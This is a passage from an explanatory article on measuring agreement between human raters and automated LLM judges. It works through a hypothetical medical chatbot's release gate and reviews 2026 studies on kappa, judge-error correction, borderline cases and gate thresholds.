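That interval may still be too narrow. The raters' overall verdicts matched on all 36 conversations with three of the assistants and on none of the 24 with the other two, so conversations with the same assistant behaved almost like a single case. If the 60 conversations were independent, the 60% agreement on verdicts would have a Wilson interval of 47% to 71%. If the sample is instead the five assistants, with three matches out of five, the interval is 23% to 88%. The conversations also came from only four scenarios,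 which is too few to resample usefully, so the study can't show how well the raters would agree on a wider range of workplace problems.

### Two samples

All of these intervals describe what might happen with other cases but the same raters, and other raters could give very different results. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, had people in three cities label the emotions in the same videos of faces. For "contemplation", kappa was 0.05 in Mexico City, 0.12 in Budapest and 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur. As they point out, a bootstrap of one city's data would miss this variation because it assumes a fixed population of raters.

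An evaluation therefore has a sample of cases and a sample of raters, and different claims depend on different samples:

| Claim | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|
| These two clinicians agree on most messages of this kind | More messages, from separate conversations |
| Other qualified clinicians would agree as often | More clinicians, recruited separately |
| Most clinicians would label this message "refer" | More ratings of this message |

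The last claim is the hardest to support for a borderline message. Suppose 60% of all qualified clinicians would label a message "refer", and the company asks three of them at random. The majority will be "answer" if none or only one of the three chooses "refer", which has a probability of

0.4³ + 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.352.

So a panel of three gives the message the minority view's label about 35% of the time. Larger panels help slowly:

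| Clinicians who would refer | Panel of 3 goes the other way | Panel of 5 goes the other way |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | 32% |
| 80% | 10% | 6% |

Reducing the 32% to 5% would take about 65 clinicians. Two panels of three would give the same label to a message that splits clinicians 60–40 only 54% of the time, hardly better than the 50% expected by chance. For messages this evenly split, the company would do better to record the split than to pay for a slightly more reliable majority label.

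### Dividing a labelling budget

A company that can afford 1,000 labels could get one label for each of 1,000 messages or ten for each of 100. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) compared such choices by simulation, using distributions fitted to real ratings of toxicity, chatbot safety and other subjective qualities. They simulated one model that answered exactly as the human raters did and another that was the same except for some added noise. The researchers checked how many labels it took to show that the noisy model was worse.

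The best way to divide a fixed number of labels between items and raters depended on how the models were scored. When each model's majority answer was compared with the human majority, more items worked better. In one simulation with 2,500 labels, the better model came out ahead 86% of the time with one rating on each of 2,500 items, 70% with five ratings on each of 500 items, and 41% with 100 ratings on each of 25 items. When the full spread of answers was compared, more ratings per item worked better. For the DICES chatbot conversations, the smallest sufficient budget was 500 labels, which gave the clearest result with 80 raters per item.

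The metric may also explain an apparent conflict between two earlier studies. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were more stable when each document was rated once than when half as many documents were each rated twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could be the better use of a fixed budget.

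But with 80 raters per item, 500 labels cover only about six conversations. That was enough in the simulation because the worse model was noisy on every item. A real chatbot may handle cholesterol questions well and fail only on questions about missed insulin doses, and six conversations could easily include none of those.

The simulations also treated every rating as coming from a different person. In practice a few people each label many items, and a lenient rater affects every item they label. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real ratings with and without keeping track of who gave them. For a set of social media comments labelled in batches of 20, keeping each batch's raters together raised the number of labels needed for majority accuracy from 500 to 2,500. For several other measures, that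 number doubled.

These studies compare two models to find which is better, and labelling errors lower both models' scores. An evaluation gate compares one score with a fixed pass mark, so the errors matter more. If 80% of clinicians would refer each message in a set, a chatbot that always refers them would match a single clinician's label 80% of the time, the majority of three 90%, and the majority of five 94%. With one rater per message, this chatbot could fail a 90% gate even though it always makes the choice most clinicians would make.

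The company could save money by having two clinicians rate every message and adding three more only when the two disagree. For a message on which clinicians would split 60–40, this method gives the minority label about 33% of the time, almost as good as a panel of five, and takes an average of 3.4 ratings. Clear messages would rarely need more than two. The company should still calculate agreement from the two original ratings, since the extra ones all come from contested messages.

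### Borderline cases as a separate group

Borderline messages may be too rare in ordinary traffic to draw firm conclusions about, so evaluators often add more. Adding them lowers overall agreement even if the clinicians label each kind of message as before. Kappa also changes, because the share of "refer" labels changes.

Suppose 5% of the company's traffic is borderline. It samples 100 clear messages and 100 borderline ones, and in each group the disagreements are split evenly between the two clinicians:

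| | Both "refer" | Both "answer" | Disagree | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clear messages | 4 | 92 | 4 | 96% | 0.65 |
| 100 borderline messages | 31 | 31 | 38 | 62% | 0.24 |
| All 200 as sampled | 35 | 123 | 42 | 79% | 0.48 |
| Reweighted, per 100 ordinary messages | 5.35 | 88.95 | 5.70 | 94% | 0.62 |

The 79% depends on the company's decision to sample equal numbers of clear and borderline messages, so it doesn't measure agreement on ordinary traffic or on borderline messages alone. Any report should give the two groups separate rows. For a claim about ordinary use, the company multiplies each clear-message count by 0.95 and each borderline count by 0.05, adds them, and calculates agreement and kappa from the totals. Averaging the two kappas with the same weights would give 0.63, which is close here but can be far off. For example, pooling the urgent-looking and ordinary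 batches gives a kappa of 0.76, although their kappas average 0.54.

Reweighting depends on knowing how common borderline messages really are. If they made up 15% of traffic instead of 5%, agreement would be 91%.

#### The phone-agent study

In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report agreement on borderline cases separately. They tested AI agents at 700 risky moments in smartphone use, such as a screen that asks for payment before a download. The agent's next action could be safe, unsafe, or a failure to do anything useful. For example, tapping an empty part of the payment screen causes no harm but doesn't show good judgement either.

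Two people who work in product operations at internet companies labelled a sample of these actions. They did not see which agent had acted, the automated score or each other's labels. Of 200 sampled outputs, 198 had labels from both:

| | Paired outputs | Agreement | Kappa | 95% interval for kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 158 | 86.1% | 0.781 | 0.685 to 0.866 |
| Borderline | 40 | 85.0% | 0.748 | 0.570 to 0.910 |

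The bootstrap kept outputs from the same risky moment together, which was necessary because several agents may have faced the same screen.

The sample is too small to show that people agree on borderline actions as well as on ordinary ones. The annotators disagreed on six of the 40 borderline outputs, and one more disagreement would have lowered agreement by 2.5 points. If we treat the outputs as independent, the true agreement rate for borderline cases could be anywhere from 16 points lower than for representative ones to 9 points higher.

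The lower limit for kappa across the forty cases is 0.57, so the annotators agreed much more than chance would predict. But forty cases are too few to show whether borderline outputs are harder to label. A study would need about 240 independent outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 86% to 76%. The outputs chosen as borderline also may not have been the ones people find difficult.

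### Repeating the ratings

Labeling more cases makes an agreement figure more precise but doesn't explain the disagreement. To help explain it, evaluators can have the same person label the same cases again later. The agreement between that person's two sets of labels is called intra-rater reliability, and evaluators can calculate it with the same formulas they use for agreement between people.

Suppose the company's clinicians agree on 90% of messages. If each clinician gives a message the same label on a second rating only 90% of the time, inconsistent judgement could explain all of the disagreement, and averaging more ratings would reduce it. If each repeats 99% of their labels, they have different standards, and asking them again will not help.

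Vanbelle's main example also applies this check to settled labels. Two medical students graded 40 images of patients swallowing, then graded them again two weeks later. They also met twice, two weeks apart, to agree on joint grades. On the scale for residue left in the throat, weighted kappa between the first and second grades was 0.54 for one student, 0.75 for the other, and 0.90 for the joint grades. The joint grades were the most repeatable on three of the four scales, but with only 20 patients none of the differences was statistically significant. The chatbot company could similarly have its clinicians adjudicate a sample of messages twice, since any change in the settled labels will change the scores based on them.

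#### Cross-replication reliability

To find out whether agreement extends beyond one group of raters, a second group has to label the same cases independently. Wong and colleagues compare the groups with a version of kappa that uses only pairs made up of one rating from each. They call it cross-kappa:

cross-kappa = 1 − observed disagreement between groups / expected disagreement between groups.

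Cross-kappa will be low if the raters within each group disagree a lot, even when the groups have the same overall tendencies. Wong and colleagues therefore also divide it by √(*K*₁ × *K*₂), where *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the kappas within each group. A result near 1 means that the groups differ from each other little more than their own members do. The study of facial expressions contains three quite different patterns:

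| Emotion and cities | Kappa within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Raters in Mexico City and Budapest applied "sadness" similarly. They agreed poorly on "awe" both within and between cities, so location explains little of that disagreement. On "contentment", each city's raters agreed moderately or well among themselves but not at all with those in the other city. A researcher with data only from Kuala Lumpur would have seen a kappa of 0.64 and had no reason to suspect that cities disagreed.

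Agreement on scope decisions could also depend on who the raters are. The six clinicians who validated VERA-MH agreed well, but they shared an employer and had trained together. If six clinicians from elsewhere learned the rubric from its written instructions and rated the same 90 conversations, cross-kappa between the two groups would show whether the agreement came from the rubric or from the original group.

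## Comparing an automated judge with human raters

One version of the chatbot might give 10,000 replies to test messages, far more than clinicians can label. Clinicians therefore label a small random sample, and an automated judge labels every reply. Comparing the two sets of labels on the sample shows how far to trust the judge on the rest.

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) graded Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, against HealthBench's criteria. They had 41,180 pairs of an overview and a criterion to grade and no clinical expertise, so they used GPT-4.1, whose grading they could check against labels that physicians had already given to other responses.

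### Choosing a fair comparison

Evaluators can compare the automated judge with each clinician or with the clinicians' majority label. Either result means little until they know how often the clinicians agree with one another, and they can easily pick the wrong figure for that agreement.

Suppose each message has a label that most clinicians would choose, and every clinician independently chooses it 85% of the time:

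| | Matches one other clinician | Matches the majority of three others |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician, or a judge that is just as accurate | 74.5% | 80.7% |
| A judge that chooses the usual label 95% of the time | 81.5% | 89.5% |

The judge in the top row is no better than a clinician, but it would seem better if a report compared its 80.7% agreement with the majority to the clinicians' 74.5% agreement with one another. The same effect raised GPT-4o's alpha in VERA-MH when the reference was the clinicians' majority.

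Adjudicated labels cause a similar problem. Many medical evaluations measure agreement with macro F1, which averages agreement on "met" and agreement on "not met" so that the rarer label counts as much as the common one. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians judged 911 items and had a macro F1 of 0.756 with each other. Against the adjudicated labels, they scored 0.858 and 0.898. These scores are higher because each physician's own label became the reference whenever the two agreed. The automated judge's labels did not affect the reference, so neither 0.858 nor 0.898 is a fair target for it.

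*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) avoids this by scoring each of three physicians against the other two, with a fourth deciding where those two disagreed. The judge passed if its macro F1 was no lower than the physicians' lower quartile, or if its 95% interval included their mean. The second condition is too generous because a smaller sample widens the interval, which makes it easier to pass.

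### HealthBench's grader

In the best-known comparison, Arora and colleagues, who created HealthBench, reported in 2025 that GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians' labels. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 randomly chosen responses and got 0.707, while the physicians scored 0.681 against one another.

GPT-4.1 is now an old model, although some evaluators keep it so that their scores stay comparable. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), for example, used GPT-4.1 for HealthBench but GPT-5.4 for the newer HealthBench Professional. Later graders have not clearly done better:

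- In *MeditronFO* (2026), Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 on all 29,511 responses in HealthBench's test of graders, against 0.672 for the physicians.
- In *JHealthBench-L*, graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 on the English responses to 52 HealthBench cases, where the physicians' own agreement was 0.728.
- In *MAM-AI* (2026), gpt-5 marked far fewer criteria as met than physicians did. Its rate was almost 19 points below their 77%, while the largest open models were too lenient.

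Overall agreement can be a misleading measure of a judge, as the gpt-5 result shows. On items where the physicians agreed with each other, gpt-5 matched their label 71.8% of the time. It matched 70.1% of their "met" labels and 81.9% of their "not met" labels, which implies that about 85% of these items were "met". A judge that always answered "met" would therefore have had higher overall agreement than gpt-5 while missing every failure.

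### Is agreement between raters a ceiling?

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute GPT-4.1's F1 of 0.709 more to limits in the labels than to the model, arguing that physicians' disagreement is "mechanically capping achievable" F1. The disagreement does cap F1, but well above 0.709.

Suppose two physicians label the same 100 responses. To fit HealthBench's published rates, assume both choose "met" for 66, both choose "not met" for 12, and they disagree on 22. Their macro F1 with each other is then 0.69, close to the published figures. A judge that matches both physicians on the 78 responses where they agree would also match one of them on each of the other 22. It would therefore match 89% of the individual labels, compared with the physicians' 78% agreement with each other, and could reach a macro F1 of just over 0.86.

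A judge that matched the physicians on all 78 responses where they agreed would score at least 0.80, however it graded the rest. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, so it must have made mistakes on some of those 78. Disagreement between physicians therefore explains only part of its shortfall.

If a share *p* of raters would choose the more common of two labels, two raters agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², while a judge that always picks the more common label agrees with a rater with probability *p*. When raters split 80–20, two raters agree 68% of the time, and the judge agrees with a rater 80% of the time. The same judge would match the majority label 100% of the time. Agreement between raters is therefore a useful benchmark for a judge, but a judge can exceed it without being better than the best raters.

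### ClinConsensus

A trained judge exceeded physicians' agreement with each other in a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), two groups of physicians each graded 5,750 responses. Both groups graded responses from 11 of the same models, which gave 82,500 pairs of judgements. The groups' macro F1 with each other, averaged over those models, was 0.772.

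| Judge | Macro F1 with group 1 | Macro F1 with group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training on physicians' labels | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 0.844 | 0.808 |

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) also found that fine-tuning on physicians' scores was the only method that consistently brought judges up to physicians' level of agreement, while adding examples to the prompt did not. Zheng and colleagues tested their judge on models whose responses it had not seen in training. But they split the data by model rather than by case, so the judge may already have learned how physicians applied the same criteria to other answers. Its lead could be smaller on new cases.

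The physicians' agreement ranged from 0.706 on responses from Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 on those from DeepSeek V3.2. The lower figures came mainly from a minority of responses with very poor agreement. For Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, macro F1 was below 0.6 on about 28% of responses, compared with 5% to 7% for the three models with the highest agreement. Many of these responses were on the boundary of a criterion, broadly plausible but leaving something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or who should avoid a drug. One physician might give credit for the implied advice and another might require the response to state it.

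The choice of physicians could also explain some of the gap. The second group had 21 to 31 physicians per model for the four models with the highest agreement, but only 4 to 12 for the other seven, where one unusually strict physician could have lowered agreement much more. Separating the two explanations would require the same physicians to grade responses from all the models.

GPT-5.1's average macro F1 of 0.759 was close to the physicians' 0.772, but GPT-5.1 was much stricter. It marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%. On the benchmark's main measure, a response gets no credit unless it meets 10 of the 30 criteria. Zheng and colleagues set that threshold from physicians' grading of other physicians' answers, then used GPT-5.1 to score the models. At these rates, a response that physicians would credit with 10 criteria would get about seven from GPT-5.1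 and score zero. Zheng and colleagues describe the resulting scores as conservative. If people set the threshold for an evaluation gate and a stricter judge applied it, the gate would reject responses that those people would have passed.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Even when a judge and a clinician choose the same label, they may have found different problems. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) used three language models to judge whether medical answers left out anything important. In one case, a clinician and a judge both marked an answer about weightlifting in pregnancy as incomplete. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge flagged missing advice on when to stop exercising and the lack of any mention of conditions such as preeclampsia.

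Among 8,725 pairs of verdicts in which both were "incomplete", the omissions cited were the same in 24.6%, partly overlapping in 45.2%, and entirely different in 30.2%. A company that used the judge's reasons to revise its chatbot could fix the wrong omission. Agreement on verdicts may also be less likely to carry over to a new set of answers if it was partly coincidental.

These percentages are rough because another model, GPT-5 Mini, decided whether two reasons matched. The three judges were also not the strongest models of 2026. In the half of the study that used HealthBench, the "clinician" verdicts came from GPT-4.1, which checked answers against physician-written criteria. The study also needs a comparison with pairs of clinicians, since two doctors who both find an answer incomplete might often name different omissions.

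### When the human label should yield

When an automated judge disagrees with a human rater, the human may be wrong. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, November 2026) analyzes 33 such disagreements. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, sorted chatbot responses into six categories, including compliance, refusal, asking for clarification, and "safe help", which means limiting assistance and offering an alternative. One human rater labelled 105 of the responses without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets of labels matched on 72 (kappa 0.56).

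Both the rater and the judge had departed from the written rubric. The judge labelled one response "compliance" although the response declined to reproduce a long book excerpt and gave a summary instead, which fits the definition of safe help. The rater labelled another response "clarification" because it ended with questions about the user's wall, although it had already explained how to hang the picture. Going by Gupta and Tanwisuth's descriptions of the 33 cases, the rater departed from the rubric in about 14 and the judge in about 16. One case is in both groups, and four were unclear.

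The analysis relied on help from AI and added no independent human ratings, so Gupta and Tanwisuth rightly kept the original labels. For nine of the rater's apparent mistakes, the judge's label fitted the rubric better. Changing only those nine would have raised agreement from 69% to 77%, but nobody had checked the 72 matching labels for mistakes that the rater and the judge shared.

Reviewing only the disagreements can make a judge look more accurate than it is. Suppose a judge mislabels 10% of replies and a clinician mislabels 5%, including 2% of replies to which both give the same wrong label. They disagree on 11% of replies. If someone reviews only those and corrects the clinician's mistakes, the judge's measured error falls to 8%, below its true 10%. The reviewer would have to check a sample of matching labels to find the shared mistakes. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) describes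 an earlier project in which experts re-reviewed items where the original label and a model's prediction differed, a method that would also miss shared mistakes.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, argue that human labels shouldn't automatically take precedence. They replicated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 language models, and also coded the texts themselves without discussing them. Recent models agreed with the authors about as often as the authors agreed with one another, and both kinds of disagreement were concentrated in the same texts. Clarifying a vague codebook raised agreement among people and between people and models.

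This is good evidence that a disagreement with a model often reflects an ambiguous text or rule, but weaker evidence that the model's label is as good as a person's. If a text misleads people and models in the same way, they will agree on the wrong label. GPT-5.5 also helped draft the codebooks, which could have made them easier for models to apply. The coders could use only the written instructions, whereas a clinician may notice a danger that the rubric's writers forgot to mention.

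The chatbot company could give disputed replies to a new clinician along with the rubric and both labels, without identifying which label came from the judge. The company should change the human label if it conflicts with a clear written rule or if the rater missed a fact in the conversation. It should not change the label just because several models agree, since they may all have made the same mistake. If the rubric doesn't settle the question, the medical director should decide it and amend the rule before the human raters and the judge label those replies again.

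### Correcting a rate for judge error

Once the company knows how often the judge errs, it can correct the failure rate that the judge reports. Here the judge's sensitivity refers to real failures and its specificity to acceptable replies. The observed rate combines correct flags and false ones:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true rate, which gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

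true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the judge flags 10% of 10,000 replies as failures, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.05 / 0.80, which is 6.25%. The counts show where the difference comes from:

| | Real failures | Acceptable replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
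| Judge flags | 531 | 469 | 1,000 |
| Judge passes | 94 | 8,906 | 9,000 |
| Total | 625 | 9,375 | 10,000 |

Nearly half the flags are false because acceptable replies far outnumber unacceptable ones, even though the judge correctly passes 95% of the acceptable replies. If the company allowed a failure rate of up to 8%, the chatbot would fail on the raw figure and pass on the corrected one.

But the 6.25% is also uncertain because the judge's error rates are themselves estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that includes this uncertainty. If the error rates were estimated from 200 replies, 40 of them failures, the interval runs from about 1% to 10%, so the company can't be confident that the chatbot meets its 8% limit. Having the judge label a million more replies would hardly narrow the interval. Clinicians would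 need to label more replies, and acceptable ones would help most because nearly all the uncertainty here comes from the estimate of the judge's specificity.

Agnoli and colleagues applied the correction to a classifier's labels for 12,175 cited statements in AI Overviews. The classifier labelled 47.1% of them as supported by their sources, with an interval of 46.1% to 48.2%. On 100 statements that people had also checked, it correctly labelled 51 of 67 supported statements and 30 of 33 unsupported ones. The corrected share was 56.7%, with an interval of 45.3% to 68.6%. The raw interval was narrow because there were so many statements, but it did not reflect the classifier's mistakes.

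The corrected figure estimates what people would have found if they had labelled every item. Lee and colleagues assume that raters don't disagree, or that a fixed procedure has already resolved their disagreements. If clinicians would resolve many borderline cases differently a second time, the correction can't remove that uncertainty.

### Borderline replies and new models

The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the sample and on the replies it later scores. This can fail if the later replies include more borderline cases. Suppose the judge passes 97% of clear acceptable replies and 77% of borderline acceptable ones. If 10% of acceptable replies are borderline, its specificity is 0.95. If a new chatbot hedges more and the borderline share rises to 35%, specificity falls to 0.90. The judge would then flag 10% of replies even if none were failures, and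 the company's old correction would still give a failure rate of 6.25%.

Automated labels are often less accurate on borderline cases. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared three ways of training classifiers to separate hateful posts from merely offensive ones. Classifiers trained in all three ways were less accurate on posts at that boundary, including those trained to preserve annotators' disagreement.

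Agreement between automated judges also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' judgments of the same responses. Their safety verdicts were fairly similar on violence and other overt harms. On automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other models mostly disagreed. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which judges were right. But the judges can't all have the same error rate when their verdicts differ this much, and a judge's error rate on violent content may not apply to its decisions about financial advice.

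A judge's agreement with human raters may also not carry over to a new model's responses, even when the subject stays the same. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a judge matched trained annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 rubric items, but every response came from one model, GLM-5. The paper warns that the result may not hold for other models' outputs.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting a judge's labels with the same error rates for every model can make a comparison between models less accurate. The paper compares two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw labels from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

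The judge was much worse at recognising Gemma's mistakes than Qwen's. The correction enlarged this mismatch because it divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one. This divisor is 0.80 in the chatbot example but was about 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. When the divisor is close to zero, the judge's verdicts contain almost no information about whether an answer is right, and a small error in the assumed rates becomes a large error in the result.

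A safer method uses human labels of replies from the model under test. Suppose clinicians label 200 random replies from the new chatbot and find that 7% are failures. The judge flags 11% of the same 200 replies and 10% of all 10,000. The simplest version of the method subtracts the one-point difference between the judge's rates from the clinicians' 7%, giving an estimate of 6%. PPI++, the version that Fiedler tested, gives the judge less weight when its labels are less informative. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

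The company should therefore have clinicians label a new random sample for every major version of the chatbot. To include enough borderline replies, it could have several models label every reply and then send clinicians a larger share of those on which the models disagree, as Nakamura and colleagues suggest. It would have to weight those replies back to their real frequency when estimating the failure rate. It should also keep sampling replies on which the models agree, because they may all have missed the same danger.

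## What to report before a gate relies on the labels

Suppose the chatbot company now releases a version only if it refers at least 95% of the messages labelled "refer". Its test set has 1,000 messages, and a first panel of clinicians has labelled 100 of them "refer". The chatbot refers 96 of the 100 and passes. A second panel labels the same messages and disagrees with the first on only ten, which it labels "refer" instead of "answer". The chatbot had answered all ten itself, so with the same replies it now scores 96 of 110, or 87%, and fails.

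Two changes would have been enough. With one, the score is 96 of 101, or just over 95%, and with two it is 96 of 102, or 94%. If a chatbot refers *s* of *n* "refer" messages and the gate requires a share *g*, the result survives at most

*s* / *g* − *n*

changes of this kind. Here that is 96/0.95 − 100, or 1.05, so the chatbot can afford only one.

The two panels agree on 99% of the messages, with 95% agreement on "refer" and a Cohen's kappa of 0.95. Few real panels agree this well, but the release still depends on which panel the company asks.

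### The usual cut-offs

Many evaluators judge agreement using the adjectives in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). A kappa below zero is "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch wanted consistent words for discussing one example, in which neurologists had sorted patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and did not test whether decisions based on labels with a kappa of 0.65 turn out better than decisions based on labels with a kappa of 0.55.

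The adjectives also leave out the uncertainty in kappa. For the ordinary batch of 200 messages, kappa was 0.28 with an interval of 0.05 to 0.50, so the clinicians' agreement could be slight, fair or moderate.

Krippendorff sets stricter cut-offs. His textbook *Content Analysis* advises researchers to rely on variables with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80. These numbers began as the working policy of a 1960s project on television violence, not as a mathematical result. Krippendorff says the right cut-off depends on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be, and he wants a much higher one when lives depend on the answer. An evaluator who cites 0.667 to justify labels for medical emergencies therefore goes against his advice.

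A cut-off also means little unless the coefficient is stated with it. In the ordinary batch, the labels would clear a cut-off of 0.80 on Gwet's AC1 (0.88) but fall far below 0.667 on kappa (0.28).

#### A fixed minimum or a calculated one

A fixed minimum for agreement can't show whether agreement is good enough for a particular gate. The company's two panels would clear every cut-off above and still reach opposite results. A minimum is easy to defend, though, because the company can set it before anyone sees the results, an outsider can check it, and a manager with a deadline can't argue it down. Low agreement is also often a sign of a fault that someone can repair, such as the missing sentence behind nearly all the disagreement over sensitive topics in *CG-Probes*.

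The alternative is to start from the cost of a wrong release decision. Let *W* be the cost of releasing a chatbot that falls short of the standard, *H* the cost of holding back one that meets it, and *q* the probability that this one falls short. By the same reasoning as for the rubric's default label, release is the better choice when

*q* < *H* / (*H* + *W*).

If a bad release is nine times as costly as an unnecessary delay, *q* must be below 10%.

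The company can turn this limit into a requirement for the labels. Suppose ten of the messages that the chatbot answered are borderline, and another panel would have the same independent chance of changing each one to "refer". The result reverses if at least two labels change. This happens 62% of the time if the chance is 20% per message, and 9% of the time, just within the limit, if it is 5%. So the company needs labels for these ten messages that another panel would confirm about 95% of the time. Agreement on the hundreds of easy messages hardly matters. The calculation is rough because it leaves out sampling error and every other label that might change.

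Costs are guesses too, and a company that wants to release can choose a convenient cost ratio after it sees the score. Using both methods makes sense because a fixed minimum can show that the rubric isn't ready, and the calculation can show whether this result, with these labels, supports a release.

### Gate rules published in 2026

Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, sets a minimum kappa of 0.6 in a protocol for testing release gates. Two reviewers independently label each proposed change to an AI system "safe" or "risky", without knowing what the gate decided. The evaluator calculates kappa before any adjudication. If it is below the minimum, the reviewers discuss the labels and try again. If it is still too low, the evaluator excludes the item from the main analysis and reports it separately.

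Calculating kappa before adjudication and keeping the reviewers blind are both good rules. The exclusion rule is harder to apply, because kappa is calculated for a set of items, not a single item. With two reviewers, an item's labels either match or don't, so the rule must mean dropping every item on which the reviewers still disagree, or dropping the whole batch. Agreement on the second attempt is also weak evidence of reliability, since it follows a discussion of the same cases. Catapang published the protocol without results, so nobody knows yet how many items it would exclude.

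#### What exclusion does to the safety claim

Suppose the company's clinicians agree that 100 messages need a referral, and the chatbot refers 97 of them. The clinicians disagree about another 20, of which the chatbot refers 12 and answers 8.

| Treatment of the 20 contested messages | Chatbot's score | Result at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 97 of 100 (97%) | Pass |
| All labelled "refer" | 109 of 120 (91%) | Fail |

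After the exclusion, the company can claim only that the chatbot refers at least 95% of the messages that clinicians agree need a referral. That may be useful to know, but users will keep sending messages on which clinicians disagree, and a chatbot is probably more likely to get those wrong. Removing every message on which the clinicians disagreed also guarantees perfect agreement on the rest, however bad the rubric is.

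Reporting the excluded items separately, as Catapang requires, solves much of this problem if the report includes the system's performance on them. Readers could not work out the second row of the table from a count of the exclusions alone.

#### AGO

AGO is a release gate for systems that search a company's documents and answer questions from what they find. Its rules cover the automated judge that scores the answers. Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, let a judge recommend human review at first and allow it to block a release only after a check against human labels. For a check that can support decisions, they ask for:

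- at least 100 labelled cases, with at least 30% in the rarer class
- a deliberate share of borderline cases
- two annotators who label independently, followed by adjudication
- a confidence interval for the judge's agreement that is narrow enough and has a high enough lower end

Changing the judge model cancels the approval, and the team has to repeat the check. This is sensible because a judge's error rates can change with the model.

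The requirement for the interval is the most useful part, but Zeloni and colleagues leave both limits to each project and give no values. One project could require the lower end of the interval for kappa to be at least 0.7, and another could accept 0.2. The minimum of 100 cases doesn't guarantee a precise estimate by itself. With 30 cases in the rarer class, a judge that correctly identifies 27 of them has a sensitivity of 90%, with an interval of 74% to 97%.

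The paper's own tests suggest that 100 cases are too few for a weak judge. Zeloni and colleagues measured how often a judge scored a well-supported answer higher than an unsupported one, where 0.5 is chance. In a pilot with 300 answers, a cheap judge scored 0.563, with an interval of 0.495 to 0.631, so it may have been no better than chance. They needed 1,200 answers to establish that it was slightly better (0.603, with an interval of 0.570 to 0.634). Fewer cases would be needed to show that a good judge beats chance.

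They also simulated the gate's comparison of an old version with a new one. When the new version's true pass rate was five percentage points lower and each version had 200 test cases, the stricter setting still released it 22% of the time. When nothing had changed, that setting blocked or sent to review 24% of new versions. The simulation did not include labelling errors, which would add to these error rates.

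Zeloni and colleagues work at Protom Group, an Italian company, and report that an unnamed IT consulting firm uses AGO with clients. The client data are private, so they tested the judges on a public dataset labelled by language models. Outsiders can't yet see how often two human annotators agree under AGO's rules, or how often a judge fails the check.

#### A limit on released errors

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, set a limit on wrong answers instead of on agreement. In their setting, one model writes an answer and another scores it. The system releases an answer if it scores high enough within a permitted number of attempts. Otherwise, a human expert takes over. Before deployment, experts judge a sample of the answers that each candidate rule would release. The method approves a rule only if the sample contains so few errors that this result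 would be unlikely if the rule's true error rate were at or above the limit. It then picks the approved rule that releases the most answers. With a limit of 5% and a confidence setting of 90%, the method has at most a 10% chance of choosing a rule whose released answers are wrong more than 5% of the time.

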